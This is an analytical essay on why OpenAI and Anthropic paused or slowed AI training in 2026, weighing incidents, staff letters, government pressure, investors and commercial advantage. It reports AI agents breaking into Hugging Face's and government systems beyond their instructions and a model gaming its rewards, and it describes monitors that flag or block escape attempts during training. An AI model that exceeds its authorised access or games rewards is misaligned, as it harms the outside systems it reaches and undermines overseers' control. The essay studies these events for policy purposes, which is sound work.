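The strongest reason not to wait for a disaster is that disasters don't reliably produce good inspectors. Bhopal killed thousands of people, yet the program the chemical industry created in response, Responsible Care, had weaker inspections than INPO, which the nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island, an accident that killed nobody.

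### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" against Anthropic would also apply to an inspection body, since the largest labs could use its rules against smaller ones. Suppose inspections cost each lab $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. If the big labs' executives also sat on the body's board, they would be judging their competitors.

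This is a good argument against some designs. Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small companies. California, for example, applies the strictest parts of its AI law only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers can also keep labs from controlling the body. The oil spill commission refused to let the American Petroleum Institute police offshore drilling because it had lobbied against stronger safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum, which helps its members communicate on policy, would have a similar conflict of interest if it became their inspector.

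The chemical industry's experience suggests that critics should worry at least as much about a body that is too gentle with its biggest members. Large, well-known companies were the most likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, which required little of them. A weak AI inspectorate could give the leading labs a certificate to cite in Congress against any proposed law.

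Newcomers can also weaken a voluntary body by staying out of it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* reports that several startups planning new reactors are balking at joining INPO. If AI startups could do the same and still find customers and investors, the established labs would pay for the inspections while their least careful competitors avoided them.

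## Whether pressure slowed the labs in 2026

American AI labs had no inspectorate and few binding rules in 2026, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work at least twice between July and the end of November. The cause is hard to identify because, in the same five months, models under test broke into other organizations' computers, lab staff published a joint letter, a senator threatened action, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

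### June to August

In June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was offering to slow down alone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI said democratic governments should make the rules, not companies acting alone. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thought a pause by a single lab would only change who was in the lead, and that it wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others.

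In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems. On 28 July, lab employees published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy from akrolsmir listed 1,171 the next day, and the total had passed 1,300 by 9 September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

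The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask any lab to slow down yet, so a lab could agree fully without changing anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the request within hours. With that support from the labs' own leaders, the request was a very mild sanction.

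On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three tests. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra, an unreleased model that might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required this slowdown and that OpenAI told the White House about it voluntarily. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

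OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

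Anthropic followed on 31 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and, briefly, its own tests. It had also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the work had resumed by the time it announced this.

### September to November

Around 7 September, Jacob Coxon, who had researched training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to get there first.

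Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before, but this time senior colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

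On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every lab give outside evaluators the access an employee has, then that labs in democracies coordinate their pace, and finally that governments coordinate worldwide. Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately.

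Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. NPR reported the same day that OpenAI would also delay its share listing (Huo 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). The listing had already been slipping toward 2027, according to Nolan's report on Coxon.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in the week of 21 September, after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its own researchers had raised. Executives from the labs were due to meet President Trump the next day. In October the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers became public, and David Robinson resigned, calling for nuclear-style safeguards.

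Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Five days later Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November until at least January.

### What changed and what carried on

The two companies changed their language most. In June they had discussed a slowdown as something for governments or groups of labs to arrange, and by September both chief executives were calling for one, though with large reservations. Amodei defined "pacing" as giving safety work time to catch up, and said it did not mean halting training. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people but also called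 it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The changes in procedure were more substantial. OpenAI began monitoring its most capable models throughout reinforcement learning, whenever they use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. A lab that spent $1 billion a year running models this way would spend about $200 million a year more on monitoring, so publicity is unlikely to be the only motive.

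Anthropic built a similar monitor, which can block an attempt to escape a test and end the task before a human reviews it. It also asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to follow a set of security rules. In November it added an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to help improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A lab can quietly drop procedures like these, but unlike a pause, they can stay in place during normal work.

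The pace of development changed least. On 28 August, ten days after describing its slowdown, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It may still have kept its word, because the run it had put on hold was for reinforcement learning, which normally comes after a new model's initial training. But outsiders could easily have read the August statement to mean that OpenAI had stopped working toward its next generation of models.

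OpenAI also released Astra by 9 September, about a month after finding that it might be dangerous enough to require a pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, at almost the same time as it disclosed its own pauses.

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, an improvement that once took six months would take three. Even with a six-week delay, it would take four and a half, still much faster than a year ago. The delay still leaves Anthropic slower than it would otherwise have been, and Amodei calls it substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

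Six weeks is short by the standard of Amodei's first essay, which said that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks even a year or two is too short. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with Beijing.

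### What each cause would lead us to expect

Five causes could account for the slowdowns, and each would leave a different pattern.

| Cause | When a lab would slow | Which labs would slow | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval by staff and the public | After a letter, march or resignation | Those whose staff objected | While the criticism lasted |
| The incidents themselves | Right after an incident | Those whose models misbehaved | Until engineers fixed the fault |
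| Government pressure | Before a hearing, new law or official meeting | All labs under that government | Until the threat passed |
| Investors | Before a share sale | Those about to list | Until the sale |
| Commercial advantage | When slowing cost little or also held back rivals | Mainly the leader | As briefly as would look convincing |

The pattern can at best suggest which of these causes mattered most, because an embarrassing incident alarms engineers, staff, officials and investors at the same time.

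### The incidents

The incidents themselves best explain the August pauses. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could execute code or reach the internet. Anthropic paused after finding cases of its own. Both companies restarted work as new protections came into use, as would be expected if they had paused to fix a fault.

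OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading labs known to have paused training by 2 September, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the same letter, so if the letter alone had caused the pauses, we might have expected those labs to pause too. Meta had also reported similar trouble in its own testing, according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026), so neither the letter nor such trouble easily explains why only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have paused. Google DeepMind or Meta could also have paused something without announcing it.

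Anthropic had slowed down before, without a public scandal. By its own account, in February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features. Engineers who see a fault can persuade a lab to spend weeks on it without help from outside critics.

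But a fault in the training tasks also makes the product worse, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix it. The February and April cases are therefore weaker evidence of how the company would treat a danger only to outsiders.

OpenAI slowed Astra for a different reason. It had promised in its Preparedness Framework to pause development of a model that reached the Critical level, and it kept the promise when Astra seemed to reach it. In February it had defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by saying the same document was ambiguous. By August journalists and officials were watching its security closely, so a similar excuse would have drawn more criticism. OpenAI's staff may also have been more frightened by what they had just seen. Either way, the written threshold gave the company a point at which to stop, and anyone could have checked whether it did.

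### Staff and the public

Some people in the industry credited the letter for the August pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?" But in the same post, Roon urged the labs to slow down next time before any "absurd loss of control events", which suggests Roon thought the incidents had mattered as well.

OpenAI's first stoppage came immediately after the attack, so probably before the letter. The two-week pause is harder to date because the company didn't answer when asked when it began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). The letter did influence the companies' vocabulary. By mid-August OpenAI was describing its pause as "pacing model development", and Amodei took the title of his essay from the letter.

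The resignations had less visible effect. Amodei's first essay appeared within a week of Coxon's departure, but neither of the two reasons he gave was criticism from staff, though a chief executive might not admit to yielding to it. After Coxon left, neither company announced a change that it linked to the resignation. Hubinger and Marks probably applied more pressure, since they were still inside Anthropic and knew its work. But both described a problem that Anthropic's leaders had long acknowledged, and neither threatened to leave.

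Staff had their clearest effect on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model hadn't quite met the company's standard. It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Researchers could stop the release because they had evidence and the company had a process for hearing it. They didn't have to embarrass the company or threaten to quit, so the case supports giving safety staff authority more than it supports shaming.

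Members of the public marched in San Francisco on 11 July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race". Neither company mentioned the march in its account of its pauses, and the labs slowed down only after their own models had caused trouble. Public fear may have made officials and employees more willing to speak, but nobody has measured this effect.

### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a quieter way for employees to affect a lab. He says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

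This could work well, because a company that loses a good candidate learns what it would have to change to hire the next one. Nobody has to organize a boycott or speak to a journalist, and the recruit gives up nothing. Unlike a general campaign of stigma, it also rewards the more careful lab. It raises L in the deterrence condition by adding the loss of recruits.

But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that because candidates for jobs at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, they may name a practice they don't care much about, which gives the other company a false impression of how important it is. He still thinks the effects are usually good. He worries more that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to set this example, which pushes everyone else to go faster (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also considers Anthropic's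 standard far too low.

The only evidence for the mechanism is Amodei's account of his own recruiting, and he names no practice that a rival adopted as a result. The mechanism would also lead labs to copy each other gradually, over many hiring rounds, whereas the August pauses were sudden and came when both labs were dealing with incidents of their own. It may still explain why a practice such as embedding outside evaluators could later spread.

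### Government pressure

OpenAI probably paused before Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down, although TechSpot points out that it announced its slowdown just over a week after the threat. The announcement described the two-week pause as something in the past, and if the pause had ended by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, several days before the threat. OpenAI had also announced its slowdown on Astra by then. Sanders could have influenced when and how the company described its pause, but probably not the decision to pause.

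Officials are a likelier influence in late September. On the evening before the White House meeting, which Brockman was expected to attend, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had just admitted that its agents had entered government websites, so it had good reason to show officials it was being cautious. But it had already paused training the week before, so the meeting may have affected only the timing of the second announcement.

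If government pressure had been the main cause, other American labs should have slowed down too, because they faced the same Congress and the same president. The consumers' antitrust lawsuit in September made it risky for labs to slow down together, so a lab was safer slowing down on its own and saying so.

Amodei's November essay has more to do with future laws, and sets out what he thinks Congress should enact, including a government power to block the training of dangerous models. It appeared shortly before a new Congress was due to take over, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing at the time. A lab that expects rules can adopt some early to show legislators that they are practical and to influence the final rules. This may be why Anthropic described its delay as a first step toward its proposed law.

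### Investors

Both companies were preparing large share sales in 2026. A lab with a recent scandal might have slowed down to reassure investors, or sped up to have a better model to show them. The planned sales therefore do little to explain why a lab did one rather than the other.

Still, a company that slowed down only to protect its listing should have relaxed after the sale. Anthropic instead announced its most costly delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in the largest listing on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company may have made the decision earlier, since training was supposed to start in November. But if it thought a delay would please investors, it had a good reason to announce it before the sale.

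The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Some coverage, including Nolan's article on the share price, described the announcement as a pause in releasing a model, but Amodei's essay describes a delay in starting to train one, which is a larger sacrifice. That makes the rise even harder to reconcile with Hermle and Leicht's view of investors. Investors may have cared more about avoiding a disaster, expected rivals to slow down too, or been reacting to something else that day.

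The listing could also have made the delay easier, because a lab with $81 billion in new money can afford to wait six weeks, while one that needs to raise money next month may have to show progress. This lowers G in the deterrence condition.

### Commercial advantage

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to go public. A leader benefits if everyone slows down by the same amount, because the others can't catch up. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

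This explains why a leader would want a general slowdown, but not why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, welcomed the idea. Perhaps they gave up nothing by supporting it, because nobody was bound to do anything. The explanation also fits poorly with a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself, since that gives rivals a chance to catch up.

The delay might be less of a sacrifice than it looks. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training on other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose Amodei if he were using a public promise as cover to keep racing. Anthropic's staff would know if he were, but the dismissals at OpenAI may have made people at any lab more careful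 about what they say to outsiders.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to projects focused on alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This makes it less likely that the delay was only for show, because those employees are expensive and their old teams still have work to do. The move may also outlast the delay.

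A third reader noted that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. As in the race game, a lab loses less by being cautious when its rival is slower, so OpenAI's earlier delay made it easier for Anthropic to accept a six-week delay of its own.

### The November delay

Anthropic's delay in November is the slowdown most likely to reflect disapproval, because the other possible causes explain it poorly. Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one led to the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. The listing was already over, and although government pressure was growing, no law yet required a delay.

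Staff opinion is the obvious remaining explanation. Axios reported the employees' fears six days before the essay. Anthropic had probably decided on the delay by then, because it had planned to begin training that month. But the employees must have had those fears before Axios reported them, so managers could have been responding to their staff rather than to the story. However, Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, so his staff may only have strengthened a decision he already wanted to make.

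Outsiders can't yet tell how much a leader acts from conviction and how much from the influence of the people around them. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes is forced to act in ways that aren't obvious. The evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could at least confirm whether the company really delayed the training, if it lets them publish their findings.

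Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Extending the delay would be much harder than starting it, especially if OpenAI finishes its new model first. By January, the August attack reports will be five months old, and critics who want the delay to last may have to cite something else.
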